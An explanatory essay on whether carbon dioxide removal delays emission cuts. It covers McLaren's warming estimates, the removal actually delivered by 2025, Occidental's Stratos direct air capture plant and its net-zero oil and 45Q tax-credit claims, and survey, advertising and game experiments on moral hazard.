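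To estimate how many emission cuts might be lost, McLaren assumed that people would be tempted to skip any that cost more than $100 per tonne of CO2, roughly the price that promoters promise for removal. Relative to a moderately high emission scenario, about 543 GtC of the necessary cuts would cost more than that. He subtracted the emissions that the 1.5°C budget still allowed (80–176 GtC) and the removal already in the models (71–281 GtC), which left 182–297 GtC.

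The three ranges add up to 257–660 GtC. At the IPCC's best estimate of 1.65°C of warming per 1,000 GtC, that is about 0.4–1.1°C. But McLaren didn't simply add the low figures together and the high ones together. The more removal governments formally plan for, the fewer expensive cuts are left to skip, so a high figure for substitution belongs with a low figure for mitigation foregone.

| | Little removal planned | Central case | Much removal planned |
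|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution and failure | 50 GtC | 156 GtC | 229 GtC |
| Rebounds | 25 GtC | 71 GtC | 134 GtC |
| Mitigation foregone | 297 GtC | 216 GtC | 182 GtC |
| Total, with rounding | 371 GtC | 444 GtC | 545 GtC |
| Extra warming at 1.65°C per 1,000 GtC | 0.6°C | 0.7°C | 0.9°C |
| Extra warming at 2.57°C per 1,000 GtC | 0.9°C | 1.1°C | 1.4°C |

The figure in the paper's summary, "up to 1.4 °C", is the highest total multiplied by the upper end of the IPCC's range for how strongly the climate responds. With that much extra warming, a policy aimed at 1.5 °C would lead to 2.9 °C. The figure depends on the worst outcome in human behaviour and a near-worst response from the climate. McLaren presents it as a plausible worst case, and it does not show how likely that outcome is.

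The emission totals are already based on the pessimistic assumptions that none of the removal people substituted for emission cuts happens by 2100 and that every cut costing more than $100 a tonne is abandoned. They leave out the possibility that work on removal encourages emission cuts, for instance by making capture cheaper for cement works. They also add together effects that partly exclude each other. McLaren acknowledges that removal nobody builds can't clear forests or help extract oil. The full total therefore requires projects that start up, cause these side effects, and then lose the carbon they stored or remove less than planned.

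Some components of McLaren's estimate are better supported than others. Grant and colleagues provide a rough check on substitution and failure. Their repeated-failure run exceeds its carbon budget by more than 400 billion tonnes of CO2 (about 110 GtC), which is within McLaren's range of 50–229 GtC, even though their target was less strict. Mitigation foregone has no such check. It makes up 80% of the total when governments plan little removal, but it is derived from a price threshold, with no observations of anyone skipping an emissions cut. McLaren called all the estimates preliminary and asked modellers to improve them.

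He nevertheless had a reason to focus on the worst case. If a government plans for cheap wind power and it proves expensive, the government can change course and lose some time. If it plans to remove CO2 after emitting it and the method fails, the CO2 is already in the atmosphere. He compares removal with nuclear fusion, which after decades of research still seems to be 30–50 years away.

### Why the models include removal

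Neither McLaren nor Grant and colleagues want research on removal to stop, and both accept that removal will have to balance the emissions that remain at net zero. In the median case among the most ambitious scenarios that Edwards and colleagues assessed, the world still emits greenhouse gases equivalent to 15.9 billion tonnes of CO2 a year when it reaches net-zero CO2, and removes 10.9 billion tonnes. Emission cuts account for 84% of the total effort up to that point and removal for 16%.

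How much of the remainder is unavoidable is harder to determine. Steel and cement makers could use the prospect of removal to argue that new low-carbon processes are too expensive, and so keep their existing furnaces. McLaren calls the emissions from those furnaces spurious "recalcitrant emissions". A model that chooses removal whenever it is cheaper than cutting emissions can't distinguish unavoidable emissions from those that emitters would rather not pay to avoid.

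Modellers also object to people treating their scenarios as plans. Edwards and colleagues stress that integrated assessment models explore what would follow from a set of assumptions and do not predict the future. On this view, a scenario with heavy use of BECCS is a warning about how much removal slow cuts would require, and it is a mistake to read it as permission to go slowly. McLaren partly agrees, and says that modellers regard their models as experimental sandpits while policymakers often treat them as "truth machines". But he thinks modellers share the responsibility, because a scenario that meets 2°C with late removal gives ministers reason to think 2°C is still possible without steeper cuts now. He recommends that modellers consistently rule out overshoot, so that late removal cannot compensate for early delay.

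Ruling out carbon removal altogether may now be impractical for the strictest target, 1.5°C. Every scenario that Edwards and colleagues count as compatible with the Paris Agreement passes 1.5°C in the early 2030s and returns to it by 2100. Even if all countries cut emissions as fast as the modellers think feasible, warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C around 2050. Removal entered the scenarios partly as a cheaper alternative to fast cuts, but after another decade of high emissions, the scenarios can't return to 1.5°C without it.

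### Removal delivered by 2025

People currently remove about 2.2 billion tonnes of CO2 a year, equivalent to 5% of gross emissions. Almost all of this comes from planting and regrowing forests. All other methods, including BECCS, direct air capture and biochar (plant matter heated into a stable charcoal), removed 2.04 million tonnes in 2025, according to Edwards and colleagues. That is about 0.1% of total removal.

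BECCS, the method that models have relied on most, removed 0.51 million tonnes in 2025 at three American ethanol plants. The largest, in Illinois, stopped injecting CO2 in October 2024 after its operators found fluid moving in the storage rock, and restarted in September 2025. These tonnages are gross figures. Analysts who count only the emissions from capture equipment and injection find that they cancel 2–13% of the benefit. When farming, land clearance and ethanol production are also counted, some such plants emit more CO2 than they capture. One study's estimate is 1.68 tonnes emitted for each tonne captured.

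Direct air capture removed about 1,500 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The previous edition gave a figure of 4,000 tonnes for 2023 because it assumed that Orca, a plant run by the Swiss company Climeworks, was working at full capacity. Records later showed that the plant had captured much less. Boundary Dam's design figures were similarly misleading, because that plant also captured less than it was designed to.

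The newer methods have consistently fallen short of plans. The first edition of the assessment added up company announcements and projected more than 11 million tonnes a year by 2025, up from 1 million in 2022. The actual figure only doubled, to 2 million. A large part of the gap came from one project, Summit Carbon Solutions' plan to collect CO2 from 30 ethanol plants in the American Midwest and pipe it to North Dakota. Local opposition led to pipeline construction being suspended until 2028. Overall, actual increases in capacity in recent years have been only about 20% of what developers projected.

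| Removal by newer methods | Million tonnes of CO2 a year |
|---|---|
| Achieved in 2025 | 2 |
| Projects operating or under construction, by 2030 | 8.4 |
| Company ambitions for 2030 | 42 |
| Median of the most ambitious scenarios, 2030 | 70 |
| Median of the most ambitious scenarios, 2050 | 3,500 |

Reaching 70 million tonnes by 2030 would mean roughly doubling removal every year. Removal by these methods grew by 36% a year between 2020 and 2025, and at that pace it would reach about 9.5 million tonnes in 2030. If developers again delivered only a fifth of the planned addition, it would reach just over 3 million. The 2050 figure looks more attainable, because 36% annual growth for 25 years would exceed it. Edwards and colleagues say the newer methods would have to grow at a rate between those of solar power and electric cars, the fastest-growing climate technologies. But those products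 had buyers who wanted electricity or transport, while most customers for removal buy it voluntarily. Microsoft alone accounts for 82% of credit purchases from newer methods.

Governments have promised less carbon removal than the scenarios use, and the gap is much larger in 2050 than in 2030. Their pledges amount to 2.5 billion tonnes a year in 2030, mostly from forests, compared with a median of 2.9 billion in the most ambitious scenarios. By 2050 the pledges reach 3.6 billion tonnes a year, compared with 8.8 billion in the scenarios. The United States' withdrawal from the Paris Agreement reduced the pledged total for 2050 by about 0.7 billion tonnes.

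The small size of these pledges counts against the simplest version of the critics' argument, in which governments follow the models and replace emission cuts with planned removal. A government deliberately relying on removal would presumably have planned more of it. But imagined offsets need no plan, because a minister can allow a new gas field in the belief that technology will deal with the CO2 later and never put a tonnage in a national target. Most governments don't say how much of their net-zero target would come from removal, so their pledges can't show how common this is.

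Further delay in cutting emissions would make countries depend on carbon removal, whether or not they had planned for it. Edwards and colleagues compared immediate action with scenarios in which countries follow their present targets until 2035 and only then cut emissions as fast as they can. The delay raises peak warming by about 0.15°C and keeps the world above 1.5°C for 68 years instead of 55. Median removal between 2023 and 2100 rises from 841 billion to 1,005 billion tonnes. Forests and soils contribute almost the same amount either way, because land is limited, so the increase would have to come from other methods, which removed 2 million tonnes in 2025.

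## Occidental Petroleum and direct air capture

Occidental Petroleum, a Houston oil company, is building a direct air capture plant in West Texas with a design capacity of 500,000 tonnes of CO2 a year. That is more than 300 times what all the world's direct air capture plants removed in 2025. Vicki Hollub, Occidental's chief executive until June 2026, said repeatedly that the company wanted carbon capture in order to protect its existing business, a motive that critics usually have to infer.

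### Taking CO2 out of thin air

CO2 makes up about 12% of a coal plant's exhaust but only about 0.043% of the air. Even a machine that caught every molecule would have to move about 1.3 million cubic metres of air to collect one tonne. Physics also sets a minimum energy for the separation. For each mole of CO2 (44 grams) it is roughly

W = RT ln(1/x)

where x is the CO2's share of the gas, T is the absolute temperature and R is the gas constant. At 25°C this comes to about 121 kilowatt-hours per tonne from air and 33 from coal exhaust. Air is nearly 300 times more dilute, but the minimum energy is less than four times higher.

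The larger penalty comes from the chemistry, because a substance that can catch CO2 from such a thin mixture must bind it tightly, and releasing it then takes a lot of heat. At Stratos, the Texas plant, fans draw air through large air contactors, where an alkaline solution absorbs the CO2. Pellet reactors then combine the carbon with calcium to make grains of calcium carbonate, the mineral in chalk. A very hot kiln, the calciner, splits the grains into lime and nearly pure CO2, and the plant reuses the lime.

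Splitting calcium carbonate takes about 4 gigajoules of heat per tonne of CO2, nine times the theoretical minimum for the whole process of separating CO2 from air, though a plant can recover some of that heat. Petra Nova's steam supplied roughly 2.5 gigajoules per tonne. At full capacity, Stratos would need about 64 megawatts of heat around the clock for this step alone. Supplying it with natural gas would release about 0.2 tonnes of CO2 for each tonne taken from the air, and the operator would have to capture that too.

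The fans, pumps and compressors run on electricity. Origis Energy has built three 145-megawatt solar plants in the same county under contract to Occidental, according to PV Tech's *Origis brings three 145MW solar projects online in Texas* (2026). If they ran at 25% of capacity and replaced gas power, they would avoid about 380,000 tonnes of CO2 a year, roughly three quarters of what Stratos is meant to remove. Occidental replies that it paid for new solar capacity and did not take existing clean power from the grid. That answers one complaint, but Texas could still have used the same panels to close gas plants.

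The plant cost $1.3 billion, according to InnovationMap, a Houston business site. Over 20 years at full capacity, that is $130 per tonne with no return for investors, or about $265 with an 8% return. If Stratos captured only 65% of its design tonnage, as Boundary Dam has on average, the $265 would rise to about $407. Energy, staff and repairs would add to all of these figures.

### Six years of start dates

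At Davos in January 2020, Hollub said Occidental would be building the plant within two years (Lacqua and Hodges 2020). Later that year Occidental and the private equity firm Rusheen Capital Management formed a joint venture, 1PointFive, to finance and develop the technology, according to Argus' *Carbon price not enough to cut emissions*. 1PointFive is now an Occidental subsidiary. The engineering company Worley joined the project, and the investment firm BlackRock invested in it.

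Construction began in the spring of 2023, and the plant was due to open at the end of 2024. In August 2025 Hollub was still promising that it would capture carbon dioxide that year. By early 2026 the target for starting the first half of the plant had moved to the second quarter, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Occidental Petroleum, 1PointFive STRATOS DAC plant nears startup in Texas Permian basin*.

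The company missed that date as well. It finished building the second half and tested the first, but then found a fault in "non-process components" (Occidental, *Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Richard Jackson, who succeeded Hollub as chief executive on 1 June, said the capture technology itself had worked as expected. In August he said he expected commissioning of the full plant to begin around the end of the year, with a move to operations in 2027 (Occidental, *Q2 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). Hiar (2026), in *World's largest carbon removal plant to open at the end of 2026*, took this to mean that the plant would start operating at the end of the year, which is earlier than Jackson had said.

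The US Environmental Protection Agency has approved Occidental's wells for permanent CO2 storage at Stratos, the first such permits for a direct air capture project, according to JPT's *Occidental and 1PointFive Secure EPA Permits for Texas Direct Air Capture Facility*. But RBN Energy reported that injection had still not started in spring 2026, and Jackson did not say in his May or August updates how many tonnes of CO2 had been captured or stored. For comparison, the largest direct air capture plant now running has a capacity of 36,000 tonnes a year.

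### What Hollub said the technology was for

Hollub told one audience that direct air capture would be "the technology that helps to preserve our industry over time". She said it would give oil companies "a license to continue to operate" for the 60 to 80 years she thought the world would need them, Nexus Media News reported. She told NPR (2023) that if companies produced oil the way she proposed, "there's no reason not to produce oil and gas forever". NPR noted that such remarks made even some of Occidental's supporters wince.

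She had described a bigger change in 2020, when she expected Occidental eventually to become a "carbon management company", with oil and gas as a supporting business, according to EnergyCapital. On her last earnings call, in May 2026, she called oil and gas development "our forte". Jackson told investors in August that the low-carbon division's core purpose had been CO2, power and emissions, because those add value to the oil business. CO2 and power make up 30% of the operating cost of a barrel from enhanced oil recovery.

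These statements are good evidence of Occidental's intent but weaker evidence of Stratos's effect. Occidental produced 1.43 million barrels of oil equivalent a day in the second quarter of 2026, more than it had forecast, while Stratos was under repair. The company's plans rest on more than 30 years of low-cost oil and gas resources, and there is no evidence that it would have pumped less without the plant. If Stratos has prolonged oil production so far, it has done so because the promise of the plant reassured people who might otherwise have put pressure on the company. At Davos, Hollub said that investors who wanted to protect the environment were "starting to make a difference" for Occidental.

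She rejected the idea that the industry needed an excuse to continue. At a New York Times climate event, the moderator, David Gelles, told her that people thought the solution was to phase out fossil fuels as fast as possible. She replied that it was "really hard to understand" how they had come to believe that, Hart Energy reported.

### One barrel of net-zero oil

Hollub's "forever" depends on what Occidental calls net-zero oil, which it would produce by enhanced oil recovery. Occidental defines a barrel as carbon-neutral when the CO2 injected to produce it equals the emissions from producing, refining and using it (Energy Digital, 2026). If the company injects more, the barrel is net-negative.

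Burning a barrel of crude releases about 0.42 tonnes of CO2. Suppose production, transport and refining bring the total to 0.50 tonnes. Net emissions depend on how much CO2 the field stores per extra barrel and where that CO2 came from. In the table, 0.30 tonnes per extra barrel is McLaren's assumption for enhanced oil recovery, and 0.84 tonnes per extra barrel is what Petra Nova's field stored in its first three years.

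| CO2 stored per barrel | Net addition to the air, CO2 taken from the air | Net addition to the air, CO2 taken from fossil gas |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 tonnes | 0.20 tonnes | 0.50 tonnes |
| 0.50 tonnes | 0 | 0.50 tonnes |
| 0.84 tonnes | −0.34 tonnes | 0.50 tonnes |

The last column does not change because CO2 from fossil gas was already underground. Putting it back prevents one emission but does nothing about the CO2 from burning the oil. The seller can call the barrel net-zero only by claiming credit for the prevented emission, which the gas company may want to claim too. The earlier Petra Nova calculation compared storing CO2 with letting it escape, which is a fair way to judge a capture unit. Calling a barrel net-zero is a stronger claim, because it means the barrel adds no net CO2 to the air.

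When the CO2 comes from the air and the field stores enough of it, the net-zero claim holds whether or not the barrel displaces other oil. An Occidental representative told PE Media Network that airlines and shipping companies could buy either this oil or carbon credits. But each tonne of CO2 can support only one of the two. The CO2 behind Stratos' credits is due to go into saline rock, where it produces no oil, so it can't also make a barrel net-zero.

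At 0.50 tonnes a barrel, a full year of capture at Stratos would cover a million barrels, less than a day of Occidental's production. Part of that production is gas, which emits less than oil for the same energy, but covering a whole year's production would still take something like 400 to 500 plants of the same size.

Cost is a further obstacle. Capturing half a tonne at $130 a tonne costs $65, before running costs or any return to investors. American crude sold for about $65 a barrel in 2025, so on these figures building the capture plant would cost as much as the oil is worth.

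### Section 45Q and the life of oil fields

Occidental therefore has a strong interest in 45Q, the federal tax credit for stored CO2. The company told the Senate energy committee that the credit was "one of the most important factors" in its low-carbon investments. In the same testimony, it asked Congress to raise the credit for direct air capture and to offer direct pay, which lets a company receive the credit as cash even if it owes little tax.

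The credit also supports projects that supply CO2 for oil production. Occidental has announced agreements to take about 2 million tonnes of CO2 a year from natural gas processing plants in the Delaware Basin, part of the Permian Basin, starting in 2029. Raw gas often contains CO2, which processors strip out before selling it. The planned supply is four times Stratos' design capacity and could double. Two other companies would pay for the capture equipment and nearly 100 miles of pipeline, but they have yet to make final investment decisions. Vishal Gupta, who runs Occidental's enhanced recovery ventures, said the supply would help "extend the productive life of existing fields" and called the 45Q incentives an important support.

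If each of those tonnes earned $85, the 2022 law's rate for permanent storage, the credits would be worth $170 million a year, or about $2 billion over twelve years. Gupta's statement is unusually direct evidence of prolongation because the company buying the CO2 says it is doing so to extend the life of its oil fields.

Occidental wants to slow the yearly decline in output from its existing wells from 25% to 20% by 2030, using CO2 injection, water injection and other methods. After five years, a well declining by 25% a year produces 24% of its original output, while one declining by 20% a year produces 33%, over a third more. Occidental has also run pilot projects injecting CO2 into shale over the past ten years. Jackson said these raised expected recovery per well by more than 45%, from about 10% of the oil in the rock to 15%, and that recovery might reach 20%.

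Whether this harms the climate depends on the same quantities as at West Ranch, and on whether the gas plants would otherwise have vented their CO2. Some of the plants are new, and if CO2 sales helped justify building any of them, the emissions from their gas would also count against the project.

Jackson also sees an opportunity in power plants built for data centres. On the call, he talked about capturing CO2 from those plants, then went straight on to the cost of CO2 for oil recovery. Climate Solutions News' *Occidental Sets End of 2026 Opening for World's Largest Carbon Removal Plant* (2026) instead describes the opportunity as selling removals to data centres.

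### Who buys the credits

Stratos' customers pay for tonnes that the plant has yet to remove. They include Microsoft, Amazon and Airbus. *Occidental's STRATOS*, an article on an investment website, also lists British Airways, All Nippon Airways, AT&T, Shopify and Eneos, the Japanese group that owns Petra Nova. JPMorgan and Palo Alto Networks have ordered a combined 60,000 tonnes, according to Decarbonfuse. Boston Consulting Group ordered 21,000 tonnes over three years and also advises 1PointFive on developing the business (BCG, 2024). Bain & Company, another consultancy, ordered 9,000 tonnes over three years (1PointFive, 2026). These four companies' orders add up to 90,000 tonnes, about nine weeks of output at full capacity.

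Bain says its purchase will address "residual operational emissions". Strictly, residual emissions are those left after a company has cut what it can, but the announcement lists no cuts. It compares the 9,000 tonnes to about 10,000 long-haul return flights in economy class. Some consultants' flights are surely avoidable, so "residual" may partly mean emissions the company would rather not cut. Direct air capture is also a small part of the carbon removal Bain buys. Bain has bought 1.1 million tonnes of removal credits in five years, an average of 220,000 a year, compared with 3,000 a year from Stratos.

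Comparing the emissions of companies that buy credits with those of companies that don't would be a poor test of whether credits replace cuts. Companies with ambitious climate targets are more likely both to buy credits and to cut emissions, so buyers could cut more than non-buyers even if credits slowed their cuts. A fairer study would follow companies before and after their first purchase and compare them with similar companies that had not yet bought credits. It would also need to separate cheap credits from expensive ones.

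A company that pays several hundred dollars to remove a tonne of carbon dioxide, rather than $10 for a forestry credit, has good reason to make every cheaper emission cut first. Expensive removal is therefore less likely to replace emission cuts tonne for tonne. It could still make a company look cleaner than it is, since the company can publicize a purchase covering a tiny share of its emissions just as it would a large one.

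### The case for buying early

Occidental argues that the world will need this technology regardless of who builds it. According to publicity for CERAWeek's *Leadership Dialogue with Vicki Hollub and Chris Ashton*, a conversation between Hollub and Worley's chief executive, nearly all expert scenarios for net zero by mid-century rely on wide use of direct air capture and other capture methods. Somebody has to pay for the expensive first plants before later ones can become cheaper, and an oil company already knows how to handle CO2, drill wells and run large chemical plants. The second half of Stratos already uses pellet reactors redesigned with lessons from the first half.

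Hollub said licensing the technology could support more than 1,000 plants (Reuters, *Occidental CEO Sees Potential to License 1,000 Carbon Capture Plants*, 2023). Going from one plant to about 1,000 means doubling the number ten times. If each doubling reduced construction costs by 10%, the $265 a tonne would fall to about $92, and if each reduced them by 20%, to about $28. Nobody can know yet which rate is closer, because the first plant of this size is not running.

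The critics' case also depends on this cost. At $28 a tonne, the construction cost of capturing half a tonne would add $14 to a barrel, and genuinely net-zero oil might find buyers. Oil use would still cause air pollution and spills, but the CO2 objection would be much weaker. At $265 a tonne, few customers would pay for net-zero oil, and Occidental's main gain would have been the promise of it.

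Occidental has become less willing to fund direct air capture on its own. It planned a second plant of the same size in South Texas, and Abu Dhabi's state oil company was considering investing up to $500 million in it, according to JPT. But Jackson now says that partners and the market need to "help pull us forward". About $400 million of yearly spending on low-carbon ventures, around 7% of this year's capital budget, will end in 2027, and Occidental counts the saving towards its plan to increase cash flow.

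## Experiments on whether hearing of a fix weakens support for emission cuts

Researchers can partly test whether a promise like Occidental's reassures the public. They tell some people about a fix, tell others nothing, and compare how strongly each group then supports cutting emissions. They have done this with surveys, Facebook advertisements and games played for money. Most of these experiments found little or no fall in support, and a few found a rise. Critics of carbon removal reply that the researchers are looking for the effect in the wrong place.

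The experiments cover two very different fixes, carbon removal and sunlight reflection, and researchers often cite results on one as evidence about the other. Sunlight reflection, also called solar geoengineering, would cool the planet without removing any CO2, for example by spraying sulphur compounds high into the atmosphere. Scientists have warned that it might disturb monsoons and increase acid rain, so fear may lead people who hear of it to support emission cuts more. Planting trees or building direct air capture plants is less likely to frighten people. The experiments leave out carbon capture at power plants, so they are only indirect evidence about promises like FutureGen's.

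### Surveys on carbon removal

Campbell-Arvai, Hart, Raimi and Wolske (2017) surveyed 984 US adults online and gave them information about different forms of carbon removal. People who read about removal in general, bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) or direct air capture saw climate change as less of a threat, and people who felt less threatened supported emission cuts less. The pattern was stronger among conservatives than among liberals. Reading about reforestation did not reduce support in this way, and it raised support among conservatives.

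This is an indirect effect, which can exist even if overall support barely moves. The overall effect of the information is

a × b + c

where a is the change in perceived threat, b is the change in support that goes with each point of perceived threat, and c is any effect the information has by other routes. Suppose that reading about removal lowers perceived threat by 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and that each point of threat lost lowers support by half a point. The indirect effect is a fall of 0.10 points. If the text also raises support by 0.06 points in other ways, perhaps by making climate action seem less hopeless, overall support falls by only 0.04. The 2017 survey did find positive direct effects in some cases, which partly cancelled the indirect ones.

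The evidence that worry affects support for climate policy (b) is also weaker than the evidence that reading about a fix affects worry (a). Researchers can randomly assign people to read a text, but they can't randomly assign how worried people feel afterwards. Worried people differ from others in many ways, and some of those differences may explain their support for climate policy.

The same four researchers later ran two more experiments, which the Ford School of Public Policy's *U-M study finds discussing carbon dioxide removal does not limit climate policy* (2022) summarises. In one, they added a message about removal to a national survey. In the other, they gave four groups different combinations of information about removal and about climate impacts such as heat waves and flooding. Reading about removal had very little or no effect on support for emission cuts, depending on the design,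 even when people also read about climate risks. Sol Hart, one of the four, concluded that public communicators "shouldn't be overly concerned" that discussing such technologies would limit support for climate policy.

If the 984 people in the 2017 survey had been split evenly into five groups, each group would have had about 200 people. Comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the ranking to about the 39th percentile. A smaller fall in support could easily go unnoticed, although it would also matter less.

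How a fix is described also matters. In an earlier survey, Raimi and other colleagues found that a highly optimistic description of sunlight reflection lowered support for emission cuts, while a more moderate one did not. Most experiments use balanced descriptions, but people selling a fix have no reason to do so. None of these surveys showed participants a claim like Vicki Hollub's that direct air capture would let companies produce oil "forever".

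Some newer surveys ask what people think of carbon removal itself. Sloot and Bostrom (2024), in *The role of framing in public support for direct air capture*, surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,891 Americans. They told some that direct air capture was essential and others that the need for it depended on future emission cuts. They also varied whether they described it as removing past or future emissions. These framings only weakly affected support for the technology. People who had already heard of direct air capture, or who worried more about climate change, supported it more, but they were also more likely to expect it to prolong the use of fossil fuels.

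Everyone in that survey first read a short introduction to direct air capture, so Sloot and Bostrom had no comparison group and could not tell whether hearing of the technology weakened support for emission cuts. Scott-Buechler (2026), in *Removing carbon, governing deployment*, also studied attitudes to removal policy among 1,488 US adults, including whether they perceived a moral hazard and what role they wanted for the fossil fuel industry. Such surveys measure what people expect a fix to do to climate policy, which may differ from its actual effect.

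### Advertisements on Facebook

People can say in a survey that they support climate policy without doing anything about it. Merk and Wagner, in *Presenting balanced geoengineering information has little effect on mitigation engagement*, measured what people did. In 2018 and 2019 they bought Facebook advertisements in the name of a large American environmental group, which the paper does not identify, and counted how many users liked its page or signed up for its newsletter. The advertisements reached about 340,000 users, each of whom saw only one version, and roughly 6,300 responded. Harvard's Solar Geoengineering Research Program, which Wagner co-directed, helped to fund the work.

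The first experiment covered only sunlight reflection and reached 171,607 users. Advertisements that presented sunlight reflection as part of "rational" or "sensible" climate policy, or as a "techno-fix", drew about as many likes as similar advertisements about clean technology. The exception was an advertisement that called solar geoengineering "Big Oil's latest excuse against climate action". Merk and Wagner compared it with one that attacked the oil industry without mentioning geoengineering. Among users interested in the environment, mentioning geoengineering raised conservatives' rate of liking the page by 0.61 percentage points and lowered liberals' by 0.74. Merk and Wagner attribute the difference mainly to how the two groups reacted to the plain attack on the oil industry.

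The other two experiments covered both removal and reflection. The baseline advertisement asked users to support the group's work on cutting emissions. A second version described removal or reflection, warned users not to be distracted by it, and made the same request. A third said the technology could limit climate change without emission cuts and asked users to support exploring it. The table gives the share of users who signed up for the newsletter.

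| Advertisement | Liberals | Moderates | Conservatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emission cuts only | 2.06% | 1.34% | 0.75% |
| Removal, as a distraction from cuts | 1.32% | 0.57% | 0.53% |
| Removal, as a substitute for cuts | 1.17% | 0.64% | 0.53% |
| Reflection, as a distraction from cuts | 0.89% | 0.86% | 0.51% |
| Reflection, as a substitute for cuts | 1.25% | 0.90% | 0.65% |

Mentioning removal cut sign-ups by 36% to 57% among liberals and moderates, far more than chance would explain, which does not look like "little effect". The drops among conservatives were too small to distinguish from chance.

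The version offering removal as a substitute for emission cuts attracted fewer people than the baseline. If people were eager to swap cuts for removal, it should have attracted more, so this result counts against the moral hazard explanation. The result for the version warning against distraction is harder to dismiss as evidence of moral hazard, because that version asked for the same thing as the baseline and still got fewer sign-ups. But its text was nearly twice as long and described an unfamiliar technology, so some users may have scrolled past. The experiment can't distinguish weaker support from less attention to the advertisement.

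The third experiment used the same messages but asked users to like the group's page, and the pattern largely disappeared. Liberals liked the page at almost the same rate after the warning about removal (2.60%) as after the baseline message (2.70%). Among moderates, the warning about reflection raised the rate from 2.55% to 3.56%. Conservatives liked the page less when the advertisement mentioned removal. Merk and Wagner conclude that the results as a whole support neither moral hazard nor its opposite. Their conclusion fits the likes, but the sign-ups support it less well.

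Both actions are small, and one advertisement is a brief exposure compared with years of company publicity. Other researchers have raised the stakes by involving money. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, told a representative sample of 2,284 Americans about sunlight reflection. The information had no significant effect on donations to climate charities, clicks on climate petitions or stated support for a carbon tax. In an earlier experiment by Merk and other colleagues, with about 650 people, learning about sunlight reflection made people spend more on carbon offsets, which the researchers attributed to fear of the technology.

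### Games with money at stake

Studies using surveys and advertisements test people one at a time, but climate policy depends on what each country expects the others to do. Economists model this with games in which groups must pay to avoid a shared loss. Cherry, Kroll and colleagues (2022), in *Climate cooperation in the shadow of solar geoengineering*, ran one with 120 American students, who earned an average of about $21. In each of 15 rounds, each member of a three-person group received 100 units of play money and chose how much to invest in protecting the group. The more the group invested, the less each member lost.

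The rules changed for one set of students after the fifth round. Once they had seen how much the group had invested, any member could also use sunlight reflection, at no cost, to make up part of the shortfall. The highest level anyone chose applied to the whole group. Too much or too little reflection was costly, and players differed in how much they wanted.

| Average investment in emission cuts, out of 100 | Rounds 1–5 | Rounds 6–15 |
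|---|---|---|
| Sunlight reflection never available | 47.7 | 32.6 |
| Sunlight reflection available from round 6 | 48.1 | 41.0 |

Investment was about a quarter higher with the option than without it. It still fell in both sets, as it usually does in such games, but more slowly with the option. Cherry and colleagues suggest that players invested more to limit how much cooling others would choose. If one member can cool the planet too much for everybody else, the others gain by cutting emissions because that reduces the need for cooling. Players did choose about 25% more reflection than was best for the group, mostly because of the member who wanted the most.

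That reasoning doesn't apply well to carbon removal. No country has much reason to fear that another will remove too much CO2, so the threat that raised investment in the game would be missing. Boldrini, Bosetti and Nunnari tested removal directly, with a laboratory game about a shared resource that players could restore after using it up. This option made players less careful only when restoration was certain to be available and cheap.

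Real carbon removal is neither certain nor cheap, but people respond to what they have been told about it. Climate modellers have often assumed that removal is certain and fairly cheap, and companies have an interest in describing it that way. The game therefore suggests that exaggerated promises are the main danger, which matches Raimi's finding on optimistic descriptions.

Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, asked whether the fear of moral hazard could itself do harm. They use "geoengineering" for both carbon removal and sunlight reflection, so their game doesn't test either one specifically. Online players formed groups of five. Four were citizens with 100 tokens each, worth one cent apiece. A disaster would wipe out everyone's tokens unless the citizens contributed a total of 160. The fifth player, the policymaker, had 60 tokens and could not contribute, but could use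 geoengineering for free. Geoengineering had no side effects and a 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% chance of stopping the disaster completely. The policymaker knew which of these odds applied. The citizens knew only the five possible odds and whether the policymaker had used geoengineering.

Citizens paid as much when the policymaker used geoengineering as when the policymaker didn't, but policymakers had expected them to pay less. When geoengineering had a 90% chance of success, 99% of policymakers used it. When the chance was 10%, only 39% did, although using it could only help.

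A short calculation explains why the policymakers' fear mattered most at low odds. Suppose a share f of groups would fall short of 160 tokens without geoengineering, and a share g would fall short with it. Geoengineering works with probability p, so a group that has it is lost only if the citizens fall short and the technology fails. Using it pays if

g × (1 − p) < f

or, equivalently, g < f/(1 − p). Let f be 20%. At p = 10%, a policymaker should hold back only if geoengineering would raise the share of groups falling short above about 22%. A slight suspicion that the citizens will relax is enough. At p = 90% the limit would be 200%, which is impossible, so even a policymaker who expects every citizen to stop paying should use it. The break-even test for a capture unit likewise leaves a wide margin only when the device works well.

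Since the citizens did not reduce their efforts, policymakers who held back the technology gave up a free chance of rescue for groups that fell short. At the lowest odds that chance was only one in ten, so the loss was small. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation in an experimental geoengineering game* (2022), an article on the same research, concludes more generally that everyone would have been better off if policymakers had used the technology.

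In a second experiment, Andrews and colleagues hid the possible odds from half the citizens and added groups that were not told about geoengineering. Citizens paid about 50 tokens on average in every version, more than the 40 each that the group needed. They paid slightly less when the instructions mentioned geoengineering, but the difference was too small to mean much.

The game leaves out the main worry of carbon removal's critics, which is that some people benefit from delay. Its policymaker loses money if the disaster happens and gains nothing by delaying, but a real minister may gain from avoiding an unpopular decision, and an oil company may gain from decades of extra sales. The game's policymakers were also ordinary people recruited online, though there is some evidence that officials make the same mistake as the players. The Oxford Martin School's *Policymakers underestimate public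 support for climate action, Oxford research finds* (2025) reports that politicians and officials greatly underestimate how willing the public is to contribute to climate action. That research did not cover removal, so it can't show whether officials hold back removal because they fear it would make the public complacent, or use removal to excuse their own complacency.

### Effects that surveys cannot see

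*Is Carbon Removal Delaying Emission Reductions?* (Carton, Hougaard and colleagues, 2023) reviews why researchers disagree on that question. Most accept that future removal replaces emission cuts in climate models, but their conclusions about the real world depend on what they study. Some study individuals and define deterrence narrowly, as a change in someone's attitudes or behaviour. Others study companies, markets and government policy. Carton and colleagues favour the broader approach and argue that studies of individuals have limited value because they tend to leave out the political and economic setting in which removal develops.

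Both sides could be right. Suppose a perfect survey finds that hearing about removal changes nobody's support for emission cuts. The energy ministry could still count 50 million tonnes of future removal toward its 2050 target and approve a gas field on that basis, and voters might never hear of the calculation. The survey would disprove the claim that removal makes the public complacent, but no survey of the public would detect the ministry's decision. Anyone who blames removal for the gas field would need evidence from the ministry.

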